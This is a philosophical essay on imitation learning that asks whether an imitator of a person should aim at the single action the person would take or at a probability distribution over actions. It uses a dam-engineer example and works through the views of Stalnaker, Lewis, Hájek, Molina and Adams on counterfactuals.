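# Imitating what a person would probably do: probability distributions in place of counterfactual facts

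## What it means to imitate a person in a situation they never faced

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of situations and the actions that another agent, often a person, took in them. After training, the system (the "imitator" from here on) receives a situation and produces an action. It is fairly clear what counts as a good imitation when the situation resembles the recorded ones. When it resembles none of them, judging the imitation requires knowing what the person would have done in a situation they never faced. Theologians and philosophers have argued over such questions since at least the sixteenth century, and some of them hold that many have no answer. One proposal is for the imitator to assign a probability to each action the person might have taken and draw its own action from those probabilities, instead of trying to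 identify the single action the person would have taken.

People already build imitators of particular individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) discusses "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a given person would. Park and colleagues built such agents for 1,052 people from interviews with them, and Toubia and colleagues collected more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans for the same purpose. The twins are attractive partly because researchers could put new scenarios to them without going back to the people. Imitation also matters for AI safety. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) disputes six arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction. If imitating people is to be a safe way of building capable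 systems, we need to know what the imitator should match when the person left no example.

### What an imitator learns from

The central object is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write the policy of the "expert", the person or program to imitate, as

$$\pi_e : S \to \Delta(A),$$

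where $S$ is the set of situations, $A$ the set of actions, and $\Delta(A)$ the set of all ways to spread a total probability of 1 over those actions. The data are typically pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, a situation and what the expert did in it. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) has the same set-up and fits the policy by raising the probability of the recorded actions.

So researchers already treat the person as a source of probabilities, but those probabilities never appear in the data. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the example of a vehicle at a crossroads. The imitator receives only the expert's action, a right turn (a "hard label"), and not the expert's probabilities of 80% for turning right and 20% for turning left (a "soft label"). Even in familiar situations, an imitator has to infer probabilities from single actions.

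In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and Hutter (2021) treat both the imitator and the human demonstrator as policies that choose actions based on everything that has happened so far, and they allow the demonstrator to behave randomly. Their imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the remaining probability to ask the human instead. Their safety guarantee relies on a comparison with a history that does not take place. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely "had the demonstrator acted the whole time", there is a limit on how likely it can become under the imitator.

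Imitators reach unfamiliar situations partly through their own mistakes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which can lead a robot to observations outside its demonstrations. An imitator that closely matches the recorded actions may therefore still fail in use. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis are more hopeful about new cases that share their structure with old ones, which is reasonable for many tasks. The hard case is an unprecedented situation, one unlike any in the records of the person's behaviour.

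### Ana and the two targets

Ana is a reservoir engineer who decides when to open the gates of a dam. Her employer trains an imitator on years of her logs, messages and reports so that it can answer for her when nobody can reach her. During a flood, a different AI system asks permission to run the gates itself until the water drops. No engineer has ever received such a request. Nobody can reach Ana, so the imitator has to reply as she would.

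She might approve, refuse, or ask for more information. Suppose the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. We have not yet said what these numbers measure or what would make them correct.

"If the system asked Ana to let it run the gates, she would refuse" is a counterfactual, a statement of the form "if A had been the case, B would have been the case". The "if" part is called the antecedent, and here it describes the situation in which we imagine Ana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) points out that the label "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, because the antecedent may turn out to be true. For example, someone can give evidence that Jones took arsenic by saying that if he had taken it, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now.

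Let $s$ be the situation at the dam, and let $s > a$ mean "if Ana were in $s$, she would do $a$". An imitator could have either of two aims.

- The point target is the action $a$ for which $s > a$ is true. It exists only if exactly one of "she would approve", "she would refuse" and "she would ask for more information" is true.
- The distribution target is a probability $p(a \mid s)$ for every action $a$, with the probabilities adding up to 1. For Ana, $p(\text{approve} \mid s) = 0.1$, $p(\text{refuse} \mid s) = 0.3$ and $p(\text{ask} \mid s) = 0.6$.

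The imitator acts on the distribution target by sampling from it. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, approves if the number is below 0.1, refuses if it is between 0.1 and 0.4, and otherwise asks for more information. Over many independent draws, about three in ten replies would be refusals, but on the night of the flood the imitator draws only once.

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes the simplest imitator with a point target, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does that. Christiano thinks the idea is more sensible than it first looks, but in the end seriously flawed. One early objection is that it is unclear what it means for a person to be in the AI's situation. Christiano's answer is to imagine the user operating the AI by remote control, so that the user's outputs have the same format as the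 AI's. This works well enough for Ana, who sits at a terminal, reads the request and types a reply. It explains what it means for her to be in the AI's situation, but it doesn't determine which reply she would type.

The choice of target changes what the imitator ought to do. Suppose there is a single reply Ana would give, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 only measure how confident one should be about which it is. Then an imitator that always asks for more information has a 60% chance of matching her. One that samples matches her with probability

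$$0.1^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.46,$$

which is worse. If matching a hidden answer were all that mattered, nobody should sample. Now suppose there is no single reply to match, and Ana really could have gone any of three ways. An imitator that always asks for more information then leaves out the refusals and approvals that were open to her, and sampling puts them back in the right proportions.

### What could settle Ana's reply

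The point target exists only if something makes one of the three counterfactuals true. Ana's record doesn't, because it contains no request of this kind. Her character doesn't obviously do so either. If she is cautious, her caution is a reason to refuse, but it is at least as strong a reason to ask for more information. With the water rising, it might even be a reason to hand the gates to something that reacts faster than she does. She also has no intentions about a request she never imagined.

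Better evidence about her character might not settle what she would do. The philosopher Robert Adams (1977) argues in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* that an agent's intentions, desires and character can't make it true that the agent would freely do a certain thing, because they don't necessitate the action. People act out of character, change their intentions, or fail to act on them. Such facts can support the weaker claim that the agent would *probably* do it.

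Robert Adams calls an action "free" only if nothing causally determines it. A reader who thinks that the state of Ana's brain and the request together determine her reply will not accept his argument as it stands. But even if determinism is true, only a fully specified situation fixes a single reply, and the antecedent "The system asks Ana to let it run the gates" leaves out the wording of the request, the hour, how high the water stands and how long she has been awake. Her reply may be a refusal or a question, depending on those details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who asked what Caesar would have done if he had been in charge during the Korean War. It sounds right to say that he would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his brutality, and catapults if it is about his choice of weapons.

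Some evidence suggests that people lack a fixed response even to questions they have already answered. Developers of digital twins score them against how consistently the original people answer when asked twice. Wang and colleagues report that Park's agents reached 86% of that consistency. Toubia's twins had an accuracy of 71.7%, or about 87.7% of the human benchmark, which puts the people's own consistency at roughly 82%. This is only weak evidence that a person's response isn't settled in advance, because some participants will have changed their minds between sessions or read a question carelessly, and none of them faced a situation like managing a flood. But it undercuts the assumption that a person has one stored answer per question, which an imitator only has to find.

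### Not knowing the answer, and there being no answer

Robert Adams opens his paper by asking whether President Kennedy would have bombed North Vietnam if he had not been shot. He replies, "God only knows. Or does He?" The question may have an answer that nobody on earth knows, in which case the problem is ignorance, and a being with complete information would know the answer. Or the question may be indeterminate, with no answer for even a fully informed being to know.

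Probabilities fit both cases, which makes the two easy to confuse. Chance is objective probability, fixed by how the world is and not by what anyone believes. Credence is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1. David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, argues that both notions are legitimate and that people can have credences about chances. He imagines someone who gives 27% credence to a coin's having a 50% chance of heads, 22% to its having a 35% chance, and 51% to its having an 80% chance. That person's credence in heads should be the weighted average,

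$$0.27 \times 0.50 + 0.22 \times 0.35 + 0.51 \times 0.80 = 0.62.$$

The average hides whether someone thinks the reply is open or just doesn't know what it would be. Two of Ana's colleagues, Ben and Carla, both give 0.3 to her refusing. Ben thinks her reply is open, and he is certain that the chance of her refusing is 0.3. Carla thinks the reply is fixed but doesn't know which way, so she gives credence 0.3 to a chance of 1 and credence 0.7 to a chance of 0, which also averages to 0.3.

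New evidence should affect Ben's and Carla's credences differently. Lewis holds that someone who remains sure a coin is fair should keep a credence of 50% in heads, even after learning that it fell heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses. He calls this kind of uncertainty resilient. If Ben and Carla read ten more years of Ana's messages, Carla should expect her credence to move towards 0 or 1, while Ben's should stay at 0.3 for as long as he is sure of the chance. In practice Ben might well lose that certainty, which makes the test less clear-cut.

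Lewis notes that resilience has a limit, because a reliable witness who saw the coin land can properly change anyone's credence, whatever the chance was beforehand. A coin that nobody ever tossed has no such witness. In *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, Alexander Kocurek discusses Alan Hájek's view that there is no particular way an untossed coin would have landed, and that anyone who thinks otherwise misunderstands chance. Kocurek replies that one could say the same about a coin somebody is about to toss, yet Hájek allows that there is a fact about how that coin will land. Hájek answers that events eventually settle claims about the future but never settle counterfactuals about chancy processes. Kocurek accepts this difference but doubts that it proves Hájek's point. Either way, the difference applies to Ana's case. Whatever she says about the request when she returns to work after the flood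 is a reply given on a different day, so it doesn't settle what she would have said earlier.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a sentence like "she would refuse" is true when the outcome is chancy. Hájek counts it as false. All three counterfactuals about Ana are then false, and there is no single reply for the imitator to target. Kocurek counts it as unsettled, which Kocurek distinguishes from false, so nothing settles which reply is the target. A third position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Stefánsson, is that such a sentence can be true even though chance prevents anyone from knowing that it is. The target can then exist but stay hidden however many records the employer collects. Anyone who insists that there must be a single answer relies on conditional excluded middle, the principle that either B would have happened if A had, or B would not have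 happened if A had.

Aiming at a distribution requires no true counterfactual about which reply Ana would give. The probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 are definite even if her answer is not, but something would still have to make them right for her and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 wrong. A trained imitator supplies a predictive distribution, the probabilities a model gives to the next response, whatever their source. Those might match Ana's chances, the credences of a well-informed observer, or neither. If facts about Ana make one set of probabilities right, aiming at a distribution removes the doubt about what to imitate. If they don't, there is still doubt about how probable each reply would be.

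## The view that there is one thing the person would do

If exactly one of the three counterfactuals about Ana is true, then the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 only measure ignorance, and the imitator should try to work out which reply she would give. The theory of conditionals that best supports this view is Robert Stalnaker's (*A Theory of Conditionals*, 1968). It implies that every question about whether something would have happened has an answer, without assuming anything about human nature.

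### One world for each "if"

Stalnaker begins with how people decide whether to believe a conditional, a statement of the form "if A, then B". Extending a suggestion by F. P. Ramsey, he proposes that they add A to their beliefs for the sake of argument, adjust their other beliefs as needed for consistency, and then check whether B is true. To define when a conditional is true, he replaces these beliefs with a possible world, a complete way that things could be. "If A, then B" is true if B is true in a world where A is true and everything else differs as little as possible from the actual world.

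The selection function picks that world. Call it $f$. Given an antecedent $A$ and a starting world $w$, it returns one world, $f(A, w)$, which Thomason and Gupta describe as the world as it would be if $A$ were true. The rule for conditionals is then

$$A > B \text{ is true in } w \text{ exactly when } B \text{ is true in } f(A, w).$$

Stalnaker puts four conditions on $f$:

- $A$ is true in $f(A, w)$.
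- $f$ returns the "absurd world", where every contradiction is true, only if $A$ is impossible.
- If $A$ is already true in $w$, then $f(A, w)$ is $w$ itself, since no other world resembles $w$ as closely.
- If $A$ is true in $f(B, w)$ and $B$ is true in $f(A, w)$, then these are the same world. This keeps the ranking of worlds consistent from one antecedent to the next.

Conditional excluded middle follows quickly. Suppose $A$ is possible. Then $f(A, w)$ is an ordinary possible world, and since possible worlds are complete, either $B$ or not-$B$ is true in it. In the first case $A > B$ is true, and in the second $A > \neg B$ is true. So

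$$(A > B) \lor (A > \neg B).$$

If $A$ is impossible, both halves are true, because everything is true in the absurd world.

Suppose the antecedent is that Ana receives the request. The function returns one world, and in that world she sends one reply. If she can only approve, refuse or ask for more information, exactly one of the three counterfactuals is true, and the reply it describes is the point target. The proof works whether or not Ana's character determines her reply and whether or not anyone could find out what she would say. It relies on $f$ returning a single world, even if another world is about as close to the actual one.

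Stalnaker also explains how we can have evidence about a world that nobody can visit. He imagines wondering what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. In that world, history up to yesterday is the same as in ours, and so are the boss and his habits. Stalnaker doesn't know how the boss acts there, but he could learn something by watching the boss respond to a similar request from someone else, or by asking the secretary about the boss's mood. An imitator would use Ana's logs in roughly the same way. If a contractor once asked her for control of the gates, her answer is evidence about what she would tell the AI system, though Stalnaker grants that such evidence isn't decisive.

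### Yes-or-no questions, bets and blame

People talk as if conditional excluded middle were true. If we ask one of Ana's colleagues whether Ana would have refused, the natural answers are "yes", "no" and "I don't know", and "no" normally means that she would not have refused. In Stalnaker's example, people contradict "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" by saying that if Kennedy were alive, we *would* be in it, which denies only the second half of the sentence. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz report in *Illusions of Commutativity* that such linguistic evidence has recently made the principle more popular.

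The same applies to blame. Suppose the imitator approves the request and the water floods a village. The people running the inquiry will want to know whether Ana would have approved it too. If she wouldn't have, the employer can't easily say that the imitator only did her job for her. Nobody at the inquiry would be satisfied to hear that "she would have approved" and "she wouldn't have approved" are both false.

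Betting on conditionals gives this view less support than it seems to. Someone who bets that Ana will refuse if the system asks her usually gets the stake back if it never asks, so settling the bet doesn't require anyone to decide what she would have done.

Judgements of confidence are better evidence, and *Talking About Worlds*, a paper on the logic of conditionals, uses them to argue for conditional excluded middle. Most people are about 50% confident that a fair coin nobody tossed would have landed heads, and about 50% confident that it would have landed tails. These add up to 100%, which leaves no confidence for the possibility that neither is true. Likewise, the colleague who gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to Ana's three replies has probabilities that add up to 1, which makes sense if she thinks that one of the three is the reply Ana would give.

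### Truths about free choices

Some people who hold that there is one thing the person would do also hold that nothing determines it in advance. The Jesuit theologian Luis de Molina worked out such a position in the 1580s, during a quarrel with the Dominicans over how God can govern history if people act freely. Molina held that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation, and brings about situations in which people will freely act according to His plans. The Jesuits called such knowledge "middle knowledge" because it lies between God's knowledge of what is merely possible and His knowledge of what is actual.

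Middle knowledge of Ana would be a function from $S$ to $A$, which gives the one action she would take in each situation. Policies in imitation learning are functions from $S$ to $\Delta(A)$, which give a probability distribution over actions instead. If Molina is right, people use distributions only because they don't know which action she would take.

According to Robert Adams, Molina explained how God knows what people would freely do by appealing to the perfection of God's intellect, which can know with certainty even what is in itself uncertain. Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit, rejected this explanation because not even God can understand more about a thing than there is to understand. Suárez held instead that each possible person has, for each situation and action, either the property of being someone who would freely do it or the property of being someone who would freely refrain.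 Nothing inside or outside the person makes them have one property rather than the other. Suárez accepted conditional excluded middle, so in his view there is always a fact about what the person would freely do.

Alvin Plantinga, who reinvented the theory in the twentieth century, stated it in terms of possible worlds. On his account, "Ana would refuse" is true if the actual world is more similar to some world in which she receives the request and refuses than to any world in which she receives it and doesn't refuse. Robert Adams objects that comparing worlds can't settle what her character leaves open.

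Defenders have two replies to the demand for something that makes these claims true. Otte (1987), in *A defense of middle knowledge*, compares them with claims about future free choices. Suppose nothing determines whether Ana will take a holiday next June. Then nothing that exists today makes "she will" true, yet many people accept that it is true if she does go, because it corresponds to what will happen. Otte holds that conditionals about free choices are true in the same way, because they correspond to what *would* happen, and are no harder to understand. He concedes that he hasn't shown that such conditionals can be true, only that Robert Adams hasn't shown that they can't.

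What happens in June will settle whether Ana goes on holiday, but no event will ever settle what she would have replied, just as none will settle how the untossed coin would have landed.

The other reply questions the demand itself. Craig (2001), in *Middle Knowledge, Truth-Makers, and the “Grounding Objection”*, observes that it relies on a disputed theory that a true statement needs a "truth-maker", something whose existence guarantees that the statement is true. Many truths fit this theory awkwardly. Dinosaurs are extinct, but no dinosaur exists to make that true. A rigid rod moving through the aether of nineteenth-century physics would have contracted, although there is no aether. Craig thinks counterfactuals about free choices may be true without any truth-maker. If they do need one, he offers "counterfacts". For example, the statement that he would buy a Mercedes if he were rich is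 made true by the fact that he would buy one if he were rich. Craig also endorses Plantinga's retort that some such counterfactuals are more obviously true than any theory on which they would need a ground.

Craig's case shows that the demand for a ground needs more defence than its supporters usually give it. But he doesn't accept conditional excluded middle for all conditionals. For example, he sees no reason to think there is a fact about whether a certain modern scholar would have scratched his head in 1982 if Suárez had scratched his own one day in 1582. Craig accepts the principle for free choices when the antecedent specifies the circumstances in full, including the whole history of the world up to the choice, which is more than any employer could specify for an imitator.

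Ungrounded facts would also be of little use to an imitator. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* argues that the principle is valid and accepts the surprising result that facts about what could or would happen do not depend only on facts about what things are actually like. Two worlds might then contain the same Ana, with the same brain, habits and logs, and still differ in whether she would have refused. An imitator trained on those logs would learn the same thing in both worlds, and if it settled on one reply, that reply would be wrong in at least one of them. Stefánsson (2017), who defends primitive counterfacts without relying on theology, describes them as unobservable, though he develops standards for asserting and knowing counterfactuals that fit this view.

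### The case from determinism

A determinist can do without such facts. Let $x$ be the complete physical state of Ana and her surroundings when the request appears on her screen. If the laws of nature are deterministic, they fix her reply as a function of that state,

$$a = F(x).$$

"If the state were $x$, Ana would refuse" is then true because $x$ and the laws together necessitate a refusal. A refusal necessitated in this way isn't free by Robert Adams's definition, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to build a good imitator.

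This is probably the best argument for a point target, since it makes Ana's reply depend on her brain and her surroundings, which are at least the right sort of thing for a machine to learn about. But $F$ needs a complete state. The imitator receives the actual request, with its exact wording, the time and the water level, so that part is easy to supply, but the state of Ana's brain is missing. On the night of the flood nobody can reach her, and perhaps she is asleep at home. In the imagined situation she is awake at her terminal, and the actual world contains no such brain state to put into $F$.

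Suppose she would ask for more information if she had been awake for less than twelve hours, and would refuse if she had been awake for longer. The antecedent doesn't specify how long she has been awake, so in Stalnaker's theory the selection function has to determine this by selecting the world that differs least from ours. But a world in which she woke eleven hours ago may be no closer to ours than one in which she woke thirteen hours ago.

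### Bizet, Verdi and "might"

David Lewis objected to Stalnaker that such ties are possible. His best-known example is whether the French composer Georges Bizet would have been Italian if he and the Italian composer Giuseppe Verdi had been compatriots. They could both have been Italian or both have been French. They could also both have been Nigerian, but that seems to take a bigger change than necessary. *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* makes the intuitive point that there is no good reason to count either the world where both are Italian or the world where both are French as closer to ours than the other.

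Lewis lets several worlds tie for closest. On his theory, roughly, "if A, would B" is true only if B is true in *all* the closest worlds where A is true. Bizet is Italian in one of the tied worlds and French in the other, so "he would have been Italian" and "he would not have been Italian" are both false, and conditional excluded middle fails. Likewise, if Ana refuses in one of the closest worlds and asks for more information in another, "she would refuse" and "she would not refuse" are both false.

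Even Lewis concedes, as *Talking About Worlds* points out, that denying both claims about Bizet together sounds like a contradiction, so his theory needs an explanation of why it does. Todd and his co-authors offer one, arguing that "it's not the case that she would" and "she wouldn't" seem equivalent because of how people use such sentences, not because of what they mean. Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, also sides with Lewis. He distinguishes denying a whole conditional from denying its second half, which allows every conditional to be either true or false even when there is a tie.

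A further objection is that conditional excluded middle, combined with Lewis's account of "might", makes "might" entail "would". Lewis treats "if A, might B" as equivalent to "it is not the case that if A, would not B". Suppose that Ana might have refused. On Lewis's account, it is then not the case that she would not have refused. By conditional excluded middle, either she would have refused or she would not have, so she would have refused. By the same reasoning, if she might have asked for more information, she would have asked. In an example from *Talking About Worlds*, that Matt's coin might have landed heads if he flipped it plainly doesn't entail that it did land heads if he flipped it.

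We have to reject either conditional excluded middle or Lewis's account of "might". In *A Defense of Conditional Excluded Middle* (1981), Stalnaker rejects Lewis's account. On his view, people who say that Ana might have refused typically mean that, for all they know, she would have refused. They can also say that she might have asked for more information without contradicting themselves, just as someone who has lost their keys can say that the keys might be in the car and might be in the kitchen. This works well when there is a fact that the speaker doesn't know. It is harder to accept for a chancy process that never took place, because someone who knew everything that did happen would still want to say that the process might have gone either way.

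### Hájek's argument from chance

Alan Hájek goes further than Lewis. In *Most Counterfactuals are False* he argues that "if the coin were tossed, it would land heads" is false whenever tails has any chance at all, even one in a million. To see why high chances don't help, imagine a coin with a 0.999999 chance of heads, and suppose that this is enough to make it true that it would land heads. The same must then hold for each toss in a series of 100 million, so the coin would land heads every time. But the chance of that is

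$$0.999999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-44}.$$

The same rule that led to this conclusion also implies that the coin would *not* land heads every time. Hájek thinks the mistake is the step from "very likely" to "would".

According to quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that when the cue ball hits the eight ball, it will tunnel straight through and the eight ball won't roll. Hájek therefore counts "if the cue ball hit the eight ball, the eight ball would start rolling" as false, along with most of the counterfactuals that people utter. He says many of them are still perfectly good things to assert, and that people mistake this for truth. He reports that philosophers of language more often find the view crazy, and philosophers of science more often find it obviously right.

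If Ana were 99.9999% certain to refuse, her employer could treat refusal as the point target for most practical purposes. When she is less certain to give one reply, the difference can matter over many requests. If she has a 1% chance of approving each of 500 independent requests, she has a $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%, chance of approving at least once. An imitator that always sends her likeliest reply never approves. And when the chances of her possible replies are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, it is hard to see what would justify saying that she would give the likeliest one and ask for more information.

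### True on every way of breaking the tie

Stalnaker doesn't insist that one of two tied worlds must really be closer. In 1968 he had already said that his four conditions don't single out one selection function, and he left the choice among acceptable functions to the context in which people speak. His 1981 reply to Lewis applies this idea using supervaluation, a technique that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had introduced for other purposes.

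A supervaluationist considers every acceptable way of making vague words precise. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Dorr (2005), in *Supervaluationism*, uses a case like the following to show that an either-or sentence can be definitely true even though both its halves are borderline. A patch of colour lies on the border between red and pink, so "the patch is not red" and "the patch is not pink" are both borderline. But "the patch is either not red or not pink" is true wherever one draws the line, because nothing is both red and pink.

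Stalnaker treats selection functions in the same way. One acceptable function picks the world where Bizet and Verdi are both Italian, and another picks the world where they are both French. Conditional excluded middle is true on every such function, because each picks a single world. So "either Bizet would have been Italian or he would not have been" is true, while each half is neither true nor false.

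Now suppose that three worlds tie in Ana's case and that $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ each pick a different one. Suppose also that she keeps her password to herself in all three.

| Claim about Ana | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She would approve | true | false | false | neither |
| She would refuse | false | true | false | neither |
| She would ask for more information | false | false | true | neither |
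| One of these three is what she would do | true | true | true | true |
| She would send the system her password | false | false | false | false |

Hájek and Stalnaker disagree about this verdict. Hájek quotes a story that Stalnaker told in 1984, in which someone runs off with a coin before Tweedledee and Tweedledum can toss it. Tweedledee is sure it would have landed heads, and Tweedledum is sure it would have landed tails. Stalnaker says neither is right unless some further fact favours one of them, while Hájek says both are wrong. He argues that since it is definitely true that the coin might have landed tails, it is false, not merely unsettled, that it would have landed heads. Someone who accepts Stalnaker's reading of "might" can reject this inference. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, Hájek also objects more generally that theories like Stalnaker's and Lewis's are wrong to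 appeal to "the most similar" worlds at all.

The dispute makes little difference to an imitator, because it has no true answer to copy on either view. On Stalnaker's theory, whatever is true on every acceptable function is a fact about what Ana would do, so the imitator should never send the system her password. It should send one of the three replies, but the theory doesn't determine which one.

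Stalnaker's reply also weakens the argument from confidence. A colleague who knows there is a tie should be certain that "Ana would refuse" isn't true. Yet she may still think that 0.3, rather than 0.03, is the right figure for it, so the figure can't be her confidence that the sentence is true. It doesn't come from the table either, where refusal holds on one function out of three. Getting 0.3 would require giving the functions different weights, and supervaluation only lists which functions are acceptable.

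## The view that there is only what the person would probably do

Robert Adams thinks we can often say something true about what a person would have done in a situation that never arose, but only something weaker than "she would refuse". His 1977 paper, which opens with the question about Kennedy, gives the clearest early statement of this view. He develops it through a story from the Bible.

### David at Keilah

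In the First Book of Samuel, David rescues the city of Keilah from the Philistines and settles his men there. Saul makes plans to besiege the city and capture him. David consults God through an ephod, apparently an instrument of divination that gave yes-or-no answers. He asks whether Saul will come to Keilah and whether the men of the city will hand David over, and the answer to each question is yes. So David leaves and hides in the hills. Saul never besieges Keilah, so its people never get the chance to betray David.

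Robert Adams reports that this was a favourite passage of the Jesuits, who took it to prove that God knew two counterfactuals about free actions:

- If David stayed in Keilah, Saul would besiege the city.
- If David stayed and Saul laid siege, the townsmen would hand David over to him.

The ephod's answers can't have been plain predictions, because both events failed to happen.

Robert Adams looks for something that could make the claim about Saul true, and rejects each candidate. An actual siege would make it true, but there wasn't one. David's staying doesn't logically entail a siege. Perhaps his staying, together with other features of the situation, would have caused Saul to attack, but then Saul wouldn't have acted freely, and the Jesuits say he would have. In an earlier abstract, *Middle Knowledge* (1973), Adams also considers whether God might have intended to cause the siege if David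 stayed, and rejects this for the same reason.

That leaves facts about Saul and the men of Keilah. Saul intended to besiege David if he could, and perhaps the city's leading men were cowardly and ungrateful. But neither the Jesuits nor Plantinga think that such facts force anyone to act, so on their view Saul might still have changed his mind on the way. The facts support only the claim that if David stayed, Saul would *probably* besiege the city, and that if he did, the men of Keilah would *probably* surrender David.

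Comparing possible worlds doesn't justify the stronger claims. Robert Adams suspects that the world most like ours in which David stays is one where Saul has a slightly different character or acts out of character, there is no siege, and the later history of Israel goes much as it really did. Nobody would conclude from this that Saul would have stayed away. So only some similarities can count, such as similarities in causal laws and in people's characters. But similarity of character can't be decisive, because we firmly believe that people might have acted out of character in many situations they never faced. Hájek also objects to relying on similarity and wants to replace it with conditional chances.

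### What a probability is enough for

Robert Adams remarks that the two "probably" claims are enough for David to act on, if he is prudent. Suppose that Saul had a 0.8 chance of besieging Keilah if David stayed, and that its people had a 0.7 chance of surrendering David if Saul did so. By staying, David would have run a

$$0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$$

chance of his own hosts handing him over. With the hills nearby, he has no need to know whether they definitely would have. The facts behind these chances are also in place before he decides. Saul's intention and the cowardice of the men of Keilah are there whether David stays or goes, so he can rely on them in making up his mind.

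The Jesuits needed more than this, because they wanted God to govern history without relying on luck. Robert Adams accepts that his view rules out such control. If God lacks middle knowledge, He takes a real risk with every free choice He permits, and there may be trillions of them. However shrewdly He acts, it isn't probable in advance that every one will turn out well. But it could still be true that if God had acted differently, He would probably have had better-behaved creatures on the whole.

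Ana's employer can plan as David does. If Ana would probably have asked for more information, the employer can make sure that someone is available to provide it. David only had to decide where to go, but an imitator has to act in the other person's place. David can use a 0.8 chance of a siege to judge how dangerous it is to stay, but a stand-in for Saul would still need a way to decide whether to march. Choosing the action at random in proportion to the chances is a further step, which Robert Adams has no reason to discuss.

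### Suárez's objection

Suárez had already considered replacing "would" with "would probably" and thought it failed. On his view, "Saul would probably besiege the city" means that "Saul would besiege the city" is probably true, and anyone who says this has accepted, if hesitantly, that Saul would besiege it. If Suárez is right, nobody can keep the weaker claim while rejecting the stronger one. Robert Adams concedes that it would be inconsistent to call a statement probably true while denying that there is any way for it to be true.

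His reply depends on where the word "probably" belongs. Compare:

- It is probable that, if David stayed, Saul would besiege the city.
- If David stayed, it would be probable that Saul will besiege the city.

Robert Adams means that Saul's siege of Keilah would have been probable, not the truth of a counterfactual about it. If David had stayed, there would have been certain facts about the situation, including Saul's intentions and character, and given those facts, "Saul will besiege Keilah" would have been probable. Nobody would have needed to know the facts, because "probably" here mainly describes a tendency in the situation. But Robert Adams requires that the facts would *definitely* have obtained if David had stayed.

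He adds that this proposal doesn't depend on any one theory of counterfactuals. Some philosophers hold that a counterfactual is true if its antecedent, together with suitable further premises, implies its consequent. They can say that "Saul would probably besiege the city" is true if the antecedent and those premises make a siege probable. Robert Adams notes that Lewis had proposed essentially the same treatment in terms of possible worlds.

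This seems to me a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, because someone can say that if this coin were tossed, it would have an even chance of landing heads, without having to say that it would land heads.

 

Suárez could still object that a "tendency" is no clearer than the property he ascribed to Saul, that of being someone who would freely besiege the city. Robert Adams has an advantage here, because Saul's tendency rests on an intention that Saul really had, while the property Suárez describes rests on nothing further. But an intention doesn't fix an exact probability, and Robert Adams only ever says "probably". His argument gives no way to get from Ana's cautious character to a 0.3 chance of refusing, rather than 0.2 or 0.4.

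### Three meanings of "0.3"

The dispute shows that "the probability that Ana would refuse is 0.3" can mean at least two things, and it could also be read as a conditional probability. In the table, $s$ is the situation at the dam, $P$ is a probability, such as someone's credence, and $\text{Ch}$ is chance.

| Reading | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Truth reading | $P(s > \text{refuse}) = 0.3$ | The probability that "if the system asked Ana, she would refuse" is true is 0.3. |
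| Conditional reading | $P(\text{refuse} \mid s) = 0.3$ | Given that the system asks Ana, the probability that she refuses is 0.3. |
| Chance reading | $s > (\text{Ch}(\text{refuse}) = 0.3)$ | If the system asked Ana, her chance of refusing would be 0.3. |

Suárez insists on the truth reading. Robert Adams's response gives the chance reading, with "tendency" expressed as a number. Ana's colleague Carla has the truth reading in mind, because she thinks the reply is fixed but unknown, while her colleague Ben thinks it is open and has the chance reading in mind.

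The two readings give very different numbers if Robert Adams is right. In 1977 he said that he couldn't understand what it would be for such counterfactuals to be true. In *An Anti-Molinist Argument* (1991), he went further and said that a counterfactual about a free choice is false whenever the action it describes doesn't take place. Someone certain of this should give "Ana would refuse" a probability of 0, even if her chance of refusing is 0.99, and do the same for "she would approve" and "she would ask for more information". The probabilities of her three replies then add up to 0 on the truth reading, but on the chance reading they can still be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 1.

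A colleague who is only half persuaded by Robert Adams, and who would otherwise give 0.3 to "she would refuse", should give it

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15.$$

This number partly measures the colleague's confidence in a philosophical theory. It would be strange for an imitator to refuse less often because its designers shared Robert Adams's doubts, so anyone who has those doubts should not use the truth reading to set the distribution target.

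He also argues in his 1991 paper that if such counterfactuals were true in the way Molina supposed, nobody would act freely. On Molina's view, God considers what we would do before deciding to create us. That decision helps to explain our existence, which helps to explain our choices, so truths about what we would do come before our choices in the order of explanation. But Ana refuses freely only if nothing earlier in that order rules out her doing something else, and the truth that she would refuse does rule it out.

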